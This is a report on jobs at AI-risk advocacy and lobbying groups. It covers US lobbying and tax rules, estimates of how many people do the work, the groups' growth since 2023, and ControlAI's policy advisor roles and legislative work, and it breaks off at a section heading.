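# Staff roles at AI risk campaigning and advocacy organizations

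## What AI risk advocacy groups do and how they are set up

AI risk advocacy groups are nonprofit organizations that press governments to act on the dangers of advanced AI. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. They fear that people will lose control of it and that the results could include human extinction. They doubt that the companies building it will hold back unless lawmakers make them. Their staff brief members of parliament, draft bills, train volunteers and run protests, and some in the United States work on elections.

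### Advocacy, lobbying and research

Advocacy means arguing for a policy and trying to get decision-makers to adopt it. A policy researcher who only publishes a paper on how a licensing scheme for AI developers might work has done at most the first part, because an advocate also has to bring the idea to someone who can vote on it.

Lobbying is narrower than advocacy. Direct lobbying means presenting a position on legislation to lawmakers or their staff, and grassroots lobbying means getting members of the public to press lawmakers on a specific policy. US tax law defines both terms in its own way and limits how much of each charities may do. *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (Alliance for Justice, 2021), a guide for charities that measure their lobbying by what they spend on it, defines direct lobbying as a communication with a legislator that expresses a view about specific legislation.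 It defines grassroots lobbying as a communication with the general public that expresses such a view and includes a call to action, such as a lawmaker's phone number or a petition. A communication must have every element of one of these definitions to count as lobbying.

"Specific legislation" can include a proposal that nobody has written down yet, but it excludes agency rules, executive orders, lawsuits and the enforcement of existing law. A policy advisor who spent a month pressing an agency over the wording of an AI regulation would be doing advocacy but not lobbying under this definition.

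Slogans are harder to classify as lobbying. In the federal regulations, eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* gives the example of a pamphlet with a coupon for readers to send to their legislators, printed with "I support a drug-free America". The pamphlet is not grassroots lobbying, because the organization backs no particular bill and the public does not link the phrase to one. A postcard to Congress reading "Pause AI" looks similar, but less so if the sender also supports a specific proposal such as a treaty. A phone drive about a particular bill is much easier to classify. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, counts about 500 constituent calls against federal preemption, a bar on states making their own AI rules.

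The tax rules for an organizer's appeal also depend on who receives it. Alliance for Justice explains that when a charity urges its own members to contact legislators about a bill, tax law treats that as direct lobbying, and that a member is anyone who has given more than a nominal amount of time or money. Making the same appeal to nonmembers is grassroots lobbying, which has a much lower spending limit.

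An analyst at one of these groups may never meet a lawmaker but write reports that her colleagues give to congressional staff. If the reports argue for something, she is an advocate in the everyday sense, because she works in an operation set up to get her arguments to people who can act on them. She would be a researcher if the same reports were only posted on a university's website.

Whether she is lobbying depends first on what she writes. In another of the regulations' examples, an organization is not engaged in direct lobbying when it gives a state legislator a paper on the state's environmental problems that takes no view on any bill or proposal. A report that takes a side on a bill may still fall under an exception for nonpartisan analysis. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), the guide to the lobbying section of the yearly nonprofit tax return, such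 a paper may advocate a position if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. A two-page brief written for the meetings, with only the reasons to vote yes, would not qualify, and the charity would have to count the cost of her hours on it as lobbying.

A report can also become grassroots lobbying because of how a group later uses it. Suppose the group sends a one-sided report on a bill to 50 people, and two months later mails it to 10,000 with a letter urging them to write to their senators. Unless there is evidence of some other purpose, the regulations treat both the report and the letter as grassroots lobbying, and any money the group paid during the six months before the larger mailing to prepare the report counts toward its limit.

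Federal lobbying registrations leave out a good part of the workforce at AI risk advocacy groups. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an organization with its own lobbyists must register with Congress if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying activities. A lobbyist must make more than one lobbying contact with officials and spend at least 20 percent of their working time on lobbying activities over a three-month period. An analyst who prepares research for meetings with officials but never contacts them is therefore not a lobbyist. Her time can still count toward the $16,000, because the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, includes such research in lobbying activities. Organizers mostly aren't counted as lobbyists either, since the act's lobbying activities exclude efforts to encourage activism by the general public,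 as Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025) notes.

### The employers and their demands

The most sweeping demand these groups make is a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* describes a network of national chapters that want the halt to last until developers can prove the technology safe and it is under democratic control. PauseAI US shares the name and the demand, but da Rui and Fournes, writing for PauseAI, call it a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach. PauseAI US wants an international treaty, and by October 2026 it had founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states and held 194 meetings with lawmakers.

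ControlAI, based in London, seeks a ban on superintelligence and works mostly through lawmakers. In its job advertisement *(UK) Policy Advisor*, ControlAI reports briefing more than 150 British parliamentarians and the prime minister's office since September 2024. It also operates in the United States, Canada and Germany.

Newer groups have joined them. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a call for a US walkout on October 20, 2026, lists Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race as partners, alongside unions and climate groups that mainly work on other issues. Vael Gates, the founder of Humans in Control, published a roundup of such organizations the following month, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026).

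Other employers work on bills that a sitting legislature might pass. The Center for AI Policy, which drafted a licensing law for advanced AI, was one until it closed in 2025. That year the main ones were:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington on most of AI policy, from present harms to biological weapons, and has its own research team.
- Encode, which backs state and federal bills and co-sponsored SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.
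- Secure AI Project, which develops safety bills for state legislatures and worked on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.
- AI Policy Network, which has lobbied Congress since early 2024 and presents advanced AI as a matter of national security.
- Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on chip security, including ways to verify where advanced chips are.
- The Future of Life Institute's policy arm, which deals with a wide range of AI questions and has a 501(c)(4) of its own for lobbying.

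These groups are now less clearly separate from those that advocate a pause. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) together with ControlAI and PauseAI. The Center for AI Safety, the charity linked to the Action Fund, committed to delivering signatures for Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a statement that calls for a global slowdown, to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in fall 2026. Staff at a group that drafts moderate bills may therefore also do some work on a much larger demand.

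Election groups try to change who sits in the legislature. The largest on the safety side is the Public First network, which consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and several super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, the network holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading developers need binding rules now. The network was active through the November 2026 midterms, in which AI-focused super PACs on all sides spent $72.3 million.

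Two other election groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, often share the "pro-safety" label. Gage puts them in a separate faction because they object to who controls AI rather than to the technology. They are related to this field, but someone looking for work on extinction risk is unlikely to find much of it there.

### How legal form shapes the jobs

A US group's tax status determines how much of its staff's time can go to lobbying and whether staff may work on elections at all. Larger tax benefits generally come with tighter restrictions, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022).

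| Legal form | Tax-deductible gifts | Lobbying | Election campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes | Within limits | Forbidden |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare organization | Generally no | No limit | Allowed if it is not the primary activity |
| Super PAC, a kind of section 527 political organization | Generally no | Generally outside its tax-exempt purpose | Its purpose |

A charity can have its lobbying judged in either of two ways. By default lobbying may be "no substantial part" of its activities, a standard that depends on the facts of each case and has no fixed number. Or the charity can file a one-page form and choose the expenditure test, which sets a limit in dollars. The limit depends on "exempt purpose expenditures", roughly everything the charity spends on its mission, including administration and lobbying itself. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives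 the scale:

| Exempt purpose expenditures | Yearly lobbying limit |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of the total |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount above $1.5 million |
| Above $17 million | $1 million |

A charity that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. This limit is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million plus 5 percent of the remaining $500,000, which is $25,000. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), at most a quarter of the $250,000, or $62,500, may go to grassroots lobbying. The charity may spend the full $250,000 on direct lobbying if it does no grassroots lobbying.

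The allowance has to cover overhead as well as salaries. If a lobbyist costs $125,000 a year in total (an illustrative figure), the whole allowance pays for two. At the same cost, the grassroots share would pay for half of one organizer who worked only on getting the public to call Congress about a bill. The permitted share falls as a charity's spending grows, from 20 percent at $500,000 to 12.5 percent at $2 million, just under 6 percent at $17 million, and 2 percent at $50 million.

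A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit pays a tax of 25 percent on the excess. If the $2 million charity spent $300,000 on lobbying, it would owe $12,500. A charity loses its tax exemption if its average spending over four years exceeds 150 percent of the limit, which in this example means more than $375,000 a year in total or $93,750 on grassroots lobbying.

The expenditure test counts only money spent on lobbying, so volunteers' unpaid hours don't count toward the limit, although spending on the staff who coach them and the software that connects their calls may. This suits a group like PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3) with a small staff and many volunteers. Under the default standard, unpaid work can count too, and the IRS asks a charity to describe all its lobbying, including work by volunteers and activities that cost nothing.

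A group that wants a large lobbying team needs a second organization to employ it. Splitting into two charities would not double the lobbying allowance if one controls the other's decisions on legislation or their boards overlap enough, because the IRS then treats them as one organization. The IRS allows a 501(c)(4) to have lobbying as its only or primary activity. Groups therefore commonly pair a charity that employs researchers and educators with a 501(c)(4) that employs lobbyists, sometimes under nearly the same name. Planning this early helps, because a charity that loses its status through too much lobbying cannot later qualify as a 501(c)(4).

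Fundraising is harder for the 501(c)(4) because its donors generally get no tax deduction, and private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one family or company, risk penalty taxes if they pay for even a little lobbying. A foundation may therefore be willing to fund an analyst who writes a report but unable to fund the colleague who uses the report to lobby Congress.

A 501(c)(4) can also do election work, but the Congressional Research Service (2024) says this must not become its primary activity. It does not have to disclose its donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors. A super PAC is a poor place to employ a policy advisor because its tax exemption covers influencing elections and appointments, which generally does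 not include lobbying on a bill.

European groups work under different rules. In England and Wales, a charity may not exist for a political purpose such as changing the law, but it may campaign for a legal change that serves its charitable aims, and no scale of monetary limits applies. ControlAI calls itself a non-profit organisation, which in Britain does not necessarily mean a charity. The international PauseAI body is a Dutch foundation (*stichting*) with public-benefit (ANBI) status, which makes gifts to it tax-deductible. PauseAI's *Legal Information* includes a 2026 policy plan that lists protests and the training of volunteer advocates among its activities. The foundation may use donations to hire staff and freelancers, but its three board members, including Meindertsma, receive only their expenses.

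## How many people work in AI risk advocacy, and how the number has grown since 2023

Roughly 80 to 100 people probably worked on AI risk advocacy in 2025, measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time employees count as one. Other reasonable assumptions give about 60 to 125. The estimate is a tally of everyone on the policy side of AI safety, most of whom are researchers or officials, multiplied by a guess at the share who are advocates.

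### The tally of the wider field

One person compiled the tally, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in about September 2025 to update an estimate from 2022. The author searched for organizations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that gathers information from the web, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. Where only some of the staff worked on AI safety, the author guessed the fraction.

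The analysis separates technical work, which is research on AI systems themselves, from non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy.

| FTEs | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The 500 non-technical FTEs work at 49 organizations. The table accompanying the analysis lists only 45 of those organizations, with 489 FTEs, so some of the sums below use the smaller total.

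The main problem with the non-technical category is that it includes much besides advocacy. Its largest entry is the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, with 50 people, followed by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, with 40. The category also includes government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 15 people at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker.

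Nine of the organizations are tagged "advocacy", and together they have 79 FTEs. PauseAI has 20, The Future Society has 18, and ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute have 10 each. The Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI Futures Project and the French group CeSIA have 5 each, and the International AI Governance Alliance has 1.

The figure of 79 is incomplete because the table's tags are a poor match for the employers in this field. Encode is tagged "governance", and the table omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, Secure AI Project and AI Policy Network.

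### Growth rates and objections to the count

On the totals above, non-technical work grew fivefold in three years, or about 71 percent a year. The author's fitted model gives a much lower rate of about 30 percent a year, for organizations and staff alike, over the period from 2010 to 2025. (For technical work the fitted rates are 24 percent for organizations and 21 percent for staff.)

The 2022 estimate of 100 people was probably too low, which would explain much of the gap. Organizations that already existed in 2022 have 294 of the 489 people in the 2025 table, so they would have had to nearly triple their staff in three years for the estimate to be right.

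The 30 percent growth figure also needs some care, because the model fitted to non-technical work is a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year. Its percentage growth therefore falls as the total rises. A line from zero in 2010 to 500 in 2025 would add about 33 people a year, which is only 7 percent growth by the end. The author also notes that growth sped up around 2023, which a straight line cannot show.

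A bigger problem is that the tables give only a founding year and a single staff figure for each organization. If the yearly totals come from those tables, they rise when someone founds an organization but not when an existing one hires. That would help explain why the numbers of organizations and staff appear to grow at the same rate. The fitted rate is better read as a measure of how fast people founded organizations.

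The number of researchers with the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300, but this is weak evidence of growth in advocacy, because advocates seldom need a Google Scholar page.

Several readers objected that the count was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued that the analysis counts only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations and misses many who do the same work elsewhere. He estimated that his own center has about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 in the table, and said that many Chinese groups were missing. Another reader said three policy groups were missing: Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations. The author had not heard of them and promised to add them.

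The argument that the count is too low is stronger for technical research than for policy. The non-technical table lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a reader from the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant questions, which would cut the entry to about 6. He suspected the same of other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. So the policy total is probably too high for the research institutes and too low for the lobbying groups. These errors partly cancel in the total of 500, but the number of advocates is probably still too low.

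### From 500 people to a number of advocates

Estimating the number of advocates from the policy total requires the ratio of researchers to advocates. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, an essay by a former employee of that group, gives a ratio of 3 to 1, from a colleague's count, and another of 5 to 1, which the essayist thinks is more realistic but does not support with a count.

With 3 researchers for every advocate, one person in four is an advocate, and 500 divided by 4 is 125. At 5 to 1, one person in six is an advocate, which gives 83. Both results rest on these assumptions:

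- The total of 500 is about right, despite the missing lobbying groups and the generous figures for some institutes.
- Everyone in the total is either a researcher or an advocate. This is plainly false. Three government bodies have 85 of the people, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 20, and Open Philanthropy has 15.
- The ratio is the same everywhere. The colleague counted only people who worked on US policy. The essayist expects the ratio to be reasonably accurate across the field but knows the European groups less well.
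- The ratio and the total draw the line around the field in the same place. The colleague left out government employees, for example, while the growth analysis has many.
- The ratio did not change between spring 2025, when the colleague counted, and September.

The government, company and grantmaking staff are easy to remove. That takes out 120 people and leaves 380.

| People in the total | Advocates at 3 to 1 | Advocates at 5 to 1 |
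|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 125 | 83 |
| 380, without government bodies, AI companies and Open Philanthropy | 95 | 63 |

The colleague's count is also a useful check because it did not depend on the total of 500. The colleague used staff websites and LinkedIn profiles to count about 56 FTE advocates and 203 researchers in the United States. Applying that ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate to the 380 people gives 83 advocates.

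The figure of 56 is close to a minimum for the whole world. It leaves out advocates who work mainly on other countries' policies, such as ControlAI's staff in London, as well as the Center for AI Policy's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs.

The essayist also guesses that there are 13 researchers for every advocate once technical researchers are included, which would mean about 79 advocates among the 1,100 people in the whole field. This agrees well with the other figures, but it is a rough impression from the same person who gave the 5 to 1 ratio. Estimated spending is at least compatible with these numbers. If direct advocacy costs about $20 million a year, the essay's best guess, a workforce of 80 to 100 would cost $200,000 to $250,000 per person, including overheads.

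The definition of an advocate could change the count a good deal. The colleague mostly went by job title, so a "policy analyst" counted as a researcher even at a lobbying group. An undated team page from ControlAI lists nine people, including two policy researchers and one policy analyst. By title, a third of the staff are researchers, although ControlAI exists to persuade lawmakers and the public. A count of jobs at advocacy groups should include all nine.

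Other advocates work at organizations whose main work is not advocacy. One reader of the essay praised Palisade Research, listed in the growth analysis as a technical security group, for employing an advocate. The essayist concedes that research at institutes such as RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology can involve working with policymakers.

These cases, and the lobbying groups missing from the growth analysis, make the low end of the range less likely, while the government and company staff included in the 500 make the high end less likely. The estimate here is therefore 80 to 100 people, which is only a rough indication of the field's size.

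### When the groups started and began to hire

Two public statements in spring 2023 started the field. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

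Both publishers already existed, the institute since 2014 and the center since 2022. Most groups that mainly campaign or lobby on extinction risk started afterwards.

| Year | What started |
|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI (May), ControlAI, Center for AI Policy, AI Policy Institute |
| 2024 | AI Policy Network's lobbying, CeSIA, AI Futures Project, MIRI's advocacy work |
| 2025 | ControlAI's work in the United States (from the middle of the year), International AI Governance Alliance |
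| 2026 | Humans in Control (January), ControlAI's recruitment for a Washington team |

An organization can exist well before it has a substantial paid staff. The Center for AI Policy hired early and held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, but the vast majority took place in the second year, once it had a fuller team.

PauseAI depended on unpaid work for much longer. Maxime Fournes, now its chief executive, worked for it full time for two years without pay, mostly in France. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a paid core team with defined roles formed only after the leadership changed in December 2025. PauseAI then hired an executive team and several country organizers.

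The organization's protests grew before its paid staff did. A handful of people came to the first protest in May 2023, and about 300 marched in London in February 2026.

ControlAI expanded abroad with few people. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had one staffer in Canada and one in Germany, and that the number of lawmakers it had briefed in those countries had grown from about 50 to more than 100 in the preceding two months.

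The number of meetings a group reports is a bad guide to the size of its staff. Under Connor Leahy, its US director, ControlAI has briefed members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and it had reached more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026. That month, *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026), an advertisement for a post in Washington, described the job as one of ControlAI's first hires in the United States and said that the group might hire more than one advisor.

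### Staff at individual groups

Staff numbers for individual groups are incomplete. For the older groups, the growth analysis gives only one estimate, from September 2025, so it doesn't show how their staff numbers have changed.

| Group | Founded | FTEs in September 2025 | Changes since |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 2023 | 10 | Recruited in Washington from May 2026 |
| PauseAI | 2023 | 20 | Replaced a large leadership team with a small paid one |
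| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | 10 | |
| Encode | 2020 | 7 | |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | 5, plus 5 in technical research | Hired a vice president of operations in June 2026 |

The best evidence comes from ControlAI, which said in its March 2026 report that a team of fewer than 15 people achieved its results from December 2024 to January 2026. ControlAI had no staff before 2023, so it grew by perhaps four or five people a year. Most of the Washington hiring came later, so the team was probably larger by late 2026.

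The estimate of 20 people at PauseAI is almost certainly too high as a count of paid staff. Da Rui and Fournes put its spending since 2023 at under $600,000, which would have paid 20 people about $10,000 a year each. They also describe a leadership team of around twenty that steered the organization until the change in December 2025, with different members at each meeting. The estimate may well come from a web page that listed this team, including volunteers. It may also include PauseAI US, a separate organization, since the table has a single entry for "Pause AI".

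If the entry of 20 should be 5, the total for the nine groups tagged as advocacy would drop from 79 to 64, so a single error could change the field's apparent size by about a fifth.

PauseAI's paid team was small in 2026. Da Rui and Fournes mention a chief executive, an organizing director and a communications director, as well as the country organizers. The French chapter has staff on its own payroll, and the German chapter gained another full-time organizer after a training conference in February. PauseAI was closer to growing than shrinking, although comparing this team with the 2025 figure of 20 would suggest a decline.

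The Center for AI Safety (2026) announced that it had appointed Phil Lau vice president of operations as part of its expansion, to build up the institution behind its research and policy work. An organization of ten people would not usually need such a post, so the center may have grown a good deal since the 2025 estimate, or that estimate may have been too low.

### How reliable team pages are

Available staff counts can differ widely, as they do for ControlAI. Built In's *ControlAI*, a job directory entry, lists 6 employees. ControlAI's undated team page lists 9 people, the growth analysis has 10 FTEs, and ControlAI's own report gives a figure of fewer than 15. Some of the variation reflects different dates. However, the directory entry has the lowest count and also lists two open jobs in Washington, which suggests that nobody had updated the headcount.

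The team page is a better source, but its date has to be inferred from its contents. It lists a policy advisor for the United States but not Leahy, the US director, so it most likely predates his appointment. A late 2026 count based on it would miss him and everyone hired after him. A dated copy from a web archive would solve this only to the extent that the group kept the page current. Team pages can also leave out contractors or mix volunteers with employees.

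Official registers cover less than they seem to. The German lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) has had an entry for ControlAI's Washington office since January 2026. The entry reports 0.00 FTEs for February to December 2025, a figure that counts only staff who lobbied in Germany. It names one lobbyist, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti, and still named no one else in November 2026, months after ControlAI reported a staffer in Germany. ControlAI also has a British company, which may employ that person.

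A team page is therefore good evidence of who held which jobs at about what time, but weak evidence of total staff numbers. These groups are so small that an error of three or four people can look like a year's growth.

### New groups or larger ones

New groups account for at least two-fifths of the growth in advocacy jobs up to 2025, and possibly nearly all of it. Of the 79 FTEs tagged as advocacy, 46 are at six groups that the growth analysis dates to 2023 or later. One of the six is MIRI, which was founded in 2000 but is listed in the analysis as a technical research group that closed in 2024 and an advocacy group that started the same year. If MIRI is not counted as new, 41 of the 79 FTEs, or about half, are at new groups. If PauseAI is also counted as 5 FTEs rather than 20, the share is about 40 percent.

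All the jobs at new groups count as growth, but jobs at older groups count only if they were added after 2022, either by hiring or by moving existing staff into advocacy. The analysis has no earlier figures for the older groups, so the new groups' share of the growth could be much higher than 40 percent.

The pattern is similar across the whole non-technical category, but it has less to do with advocacy. Organizations established in 2023 or later have 195 of the category's 489 FTEs, and 85 of those 195 are at government bodies.

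In 2026, existing groups seem to have done more of the hiring. ControlAI recruited in Washington, PauseAI hired its executive team, and the Center for AI Safety said it was expanding. ControlAI also planned to set up a presence in every G7 country.

New groups also kept appearing. Humans in Control started in January 2026, and in August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over from Vael Gates as executive director. Humans in Control (2026) describes a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams. A group using this model can spread to many towns while adding few jobs.

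## Lobbying and public affairs jobs in advertisements and lobbying disclosures

Lobbyists at AI risk groups spend much of their time getting meetings. ControlAI's advertisements for policy advisors in London and Washington describe this work in some detail. Groups that work on bills also need people who can draft and edit legislation. In the United States, quarterly lobbying reports identify some of these people and show roughly what their work costs.

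### ControlAI's policy advisors

ControlAI's policy advisors ask lawmakers to say publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. When ControlAI advertised for an advisor in London in 2025, the duties were to brief parliamentarians and civil servants, win commitments to act, and build a coalition across government, academia and industry. The advisor would also test messages and report on progress toward targets, such as "30 engaged members of Parliament by June".

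ControlAI did not define "engaged", and the figure of 30 may have been only an example. It would still have been an ambitious target, because at the time ControlAI had persuaded just over 25 British lawmakers to acknowledge the risk, possibly including members of the House of Lords.

The London job that ControlAI advertised in 2026 was narrower. It mainly involved briefing members of both houses of Parliament. On a typical day, the employee might email an MP's office in the morning, give a briefing before lunch, and follow up with three other offices in the afternoon.

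| | London, 2025 | London, 2026 | Washington, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Head of advocacy | UK parliamentary lead | US director |
| Experience wanted | A relevant degree and at least two years in parliament, the civil service, a think tank or public affairs | Knowledge of Parliament is useful but not required | Open to early-career candidates; a national security background helps |
| Knowledge of AI | Experience with AI safety or another technical subject, or the ability to learn fast | Not required | Not required |
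| Hiring steps after résumé review | Take-home tasks and several phone screens | One take-home task, one online interview and one in-person interview | Short screening interview, two-hour work task, interview with the US director, conversation with the chief executive |
| Expected length | 2 to 6 weeks | 3 to 5 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks |

The biggest change between 2025 and 2026 is that ControlAI stopped asking for a degree and work experience. This may matter less than it seems, since ControlAI called the 2025 qualifications "ideal" and encouraged people who lacked some of them to apply. ControlAI's *Policy Advisor*, one of two versions of the Washington advertisement, says a technical background is not required because ControlAI has found that exceptional people who share its mission can learn much of the job quickly. This is the employer's impression, and the advertisement gives no figures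 on how ControlAI's recruits have done.

ControlAI's 2026 requirements for advisors are mostly about temperament. Advisors in Washington have to keep going after hearing "no" dozens of times, and those in London have to stick to the team's agreed positions when a politician disagrees with them. For both jobs, ControlAI discourages applicants who mainly want to do research or write reports. Someone who wants to develop and argue for their own view of AI policy would probably be unhappy in the job.

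For its Washington jobs, ControlAI also considers whom a candidate can reach. The version it posted in May 2026 focuses on Republican members of Congress and the national security community, and lists military service or intelligence work as a strong plus. The other version seeks a wider range of candidates, including former congressional staff and people with media skills or strong conservative networks. ControlAI doesn't explain its interest in Republicans in either version, but the party controlled both houses of Congress at the time. ControlAI also wanted advisors who would be credible with both parties.

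ControlAI can offer visa help to exceptional hires in London, but it does not sponsor visas for the Washington post. The Washington job is in person and involves some international travel.

### From the first email to the record

The duties in ControlAI's advertisements form a cycle that an advisor repeats with each office. The advisor first chooses which offices to approach, and in Washington would give priority to Republicans and people who work on national security. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, said in a 2025 appeal for funds that his group looked for staffers in key offices or on key committees. These staffers handle AI for a lawmaker and are usually much easier to meet than the lawmaker.

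A Washington advisor might then send cold emails to dozens of legislative staffers in a morning, each tailored to the office, and follow up with those who do not answer. The Center for AI Policy also met staffers by hosting happy hours and holding expert panels on subjects they already cared about, such as AI and music or AI and education. Green-Lowe thought press coverage helped too, because staffers who had read about the group were more likely to accept a meeting.

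The Center for AI Policy's meetings lasted 30 minutes. At ControlAI, a new advisor may at first support a senior colleague who gives the briefing, and later hold meetings alone. The advisor describes the state of AI, explains why superintelligence could threaten national security and human survival, and suggests what the United States could do about it. Much of this is basic education. Green-Lowe was startled by how many congressional staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks.

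The advisor then makes a request. ControlAI usually asks the lawmaker to take a public stance, which in Britain has often meant supporting its campaign on superintelligence. By spring 2026 it had briefed more than 160 British parliamentarians, and more than 110 lawmakers supported the campaign. If all the supporters were briefed first, about two-thirds of those briefed agreed, but the true rate could be lower because some may have signed without a briefing.

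Lobbyists can ask lawmakers who agree with them to do more. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also claims credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. These are better signs of influence than a count of briefings, although it is hard to know how many would have happened anyway.

After the meeting, the advisor follows up. The Center for AI Policy, for example, went back to most of the relevant staffers about once a quarter. Staffers change jobs often, so relationships may not last long unless someone maintains them. The advisor also records progress toward the team's goals and uses what happened in the meeting to improve the briefing materials, sometimes the same evening. In the United States, the employer also needs good records to work out who legally counts as a lobbyist and what it must report.

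### How work on bills differs

Green-Lowe joined the Center for AI Policy as its legislative director, and his duties are a fair example of legislative work at an advocacy group. He wrote and edited the group's own model bill, and he read other people's proposals to decide whether to suggest changes or endorse them.

The model bill, the Responsible AI Act, would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a system's release if it was not satisfied with the audit. The group published the bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans, giving private auditors a larger role and officials a smaller one. A drafter therefore has to understand both the technology and what each party will accept. ControlAI's advisors need to know what each party will accept but can leave most of the drafting to others.

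Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a group with its own draft has to find a sponsor. Green-Lowe wrote that most congressional offices want to support only bills with a good chance of passing, and that staffers often asked him what another group thought of a proposal. To answer them, his staff had to keep up with technology companies, open-source developers, academics and copyright holders. Some of this work was looking for allies, but it was also useful to know who would object and why.

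Editing a congressional office's own bill can be quicker than finding a sponsor for a new one. Three offices accepted the Center for AI Policy's edits to their proposals. Such edits might give a safety office more power, protect its officials' financial independence, or assign a new authority to an agency able to use it. None of the bills passed, and Green-Lowe did not name the offices because doing so would have broken Washington's norms. Outsiders cannot easily check this kind of success, which is a problem for a lobbyist who has to show donors results.

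An endorsement takes less work but is public. The group endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organization listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million measure to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. Green-Lowe argued that when no advocate endorses such a bill, Congress concludes that experts do not consider the risk important.

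The annual defense and spending bills offer another route, because Congress has to pass them. Several offices invited the group to suggest AI safety measures for these bills, and it submitted 15 proposals. This work requires good timing and the ability to fit a request into someone else's bill. Encode AI (2025) reported lobbying on the defense bill at about the same time, for provisions on an AI reliability program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and for rules on weapons of mass destruction in some defense purchases.

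The two kinds of job overlap a good deal, since both involve emails, short meetings and a lot of follow-up. But a ControlAI advisor can count a lawmaker's public statement as a success, while someone who works on bills may spend months on a paragraph that never becomes law.

### Who has to register and what they report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act's threshold of 20 percent of working time comes to about 104 hours a quarter, or one day a week, for someone who works 40 hours a week. Preparation counts as lobbying, so an advisor who spends two hours preparing for a half-hour meeting adds two and a half hours to the total.

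A lobbyist must also make more than one lobbying contact, meaning a communication with a covered official about matters such as legislation, including legislation not yet introduced. An email that only requests a meeting does not count, but one that also argues for a ban on superintelligence probably does. A ControlAI advisor who did the job as advertised would therefore almost certainly be a lobbyist. The case would be less clear for an advisor who explained the risks but never asked for a law.

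An employer must register once its lobbying spending passes $16,000 a quarter, and one full-time lobbyist is usually enough to pass that threshold. ControlAI's Washington salary range starts at $90,000 a year, which is $22,500 a quarter before any other expenses. ControlAI's US company is registered.

Many groups also hire lobbying firms. A firm has to register separately for each client, while an organization with its own lobbyists ticks a box marked "Self". Neil Hill Global Strategies, for example, registered to lobby for Americans for Responsible Innovation. One group's lobbying can therefore be spread over several registrations and sets of quarterly reports.

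A quarterly report has to include:

- the total income or expenses from lobbying, rounded to the nearest $10,000
- the general issue areas, such as defense or science, and the specific bills or topics in each
- whether the lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate or particular federal agencies
- the name of each lobbyist in each issue area, with any past government posts that the act covers
- any interest that foreign entities have in the issues.

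An organization that reports its expenses can use the act's definition of lobbying or one of two definitions from the tax code. Two groups with the same staff and costs could therefore report different sums. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation both used the act's definition in the reports discussed below.

### The people named in the reports

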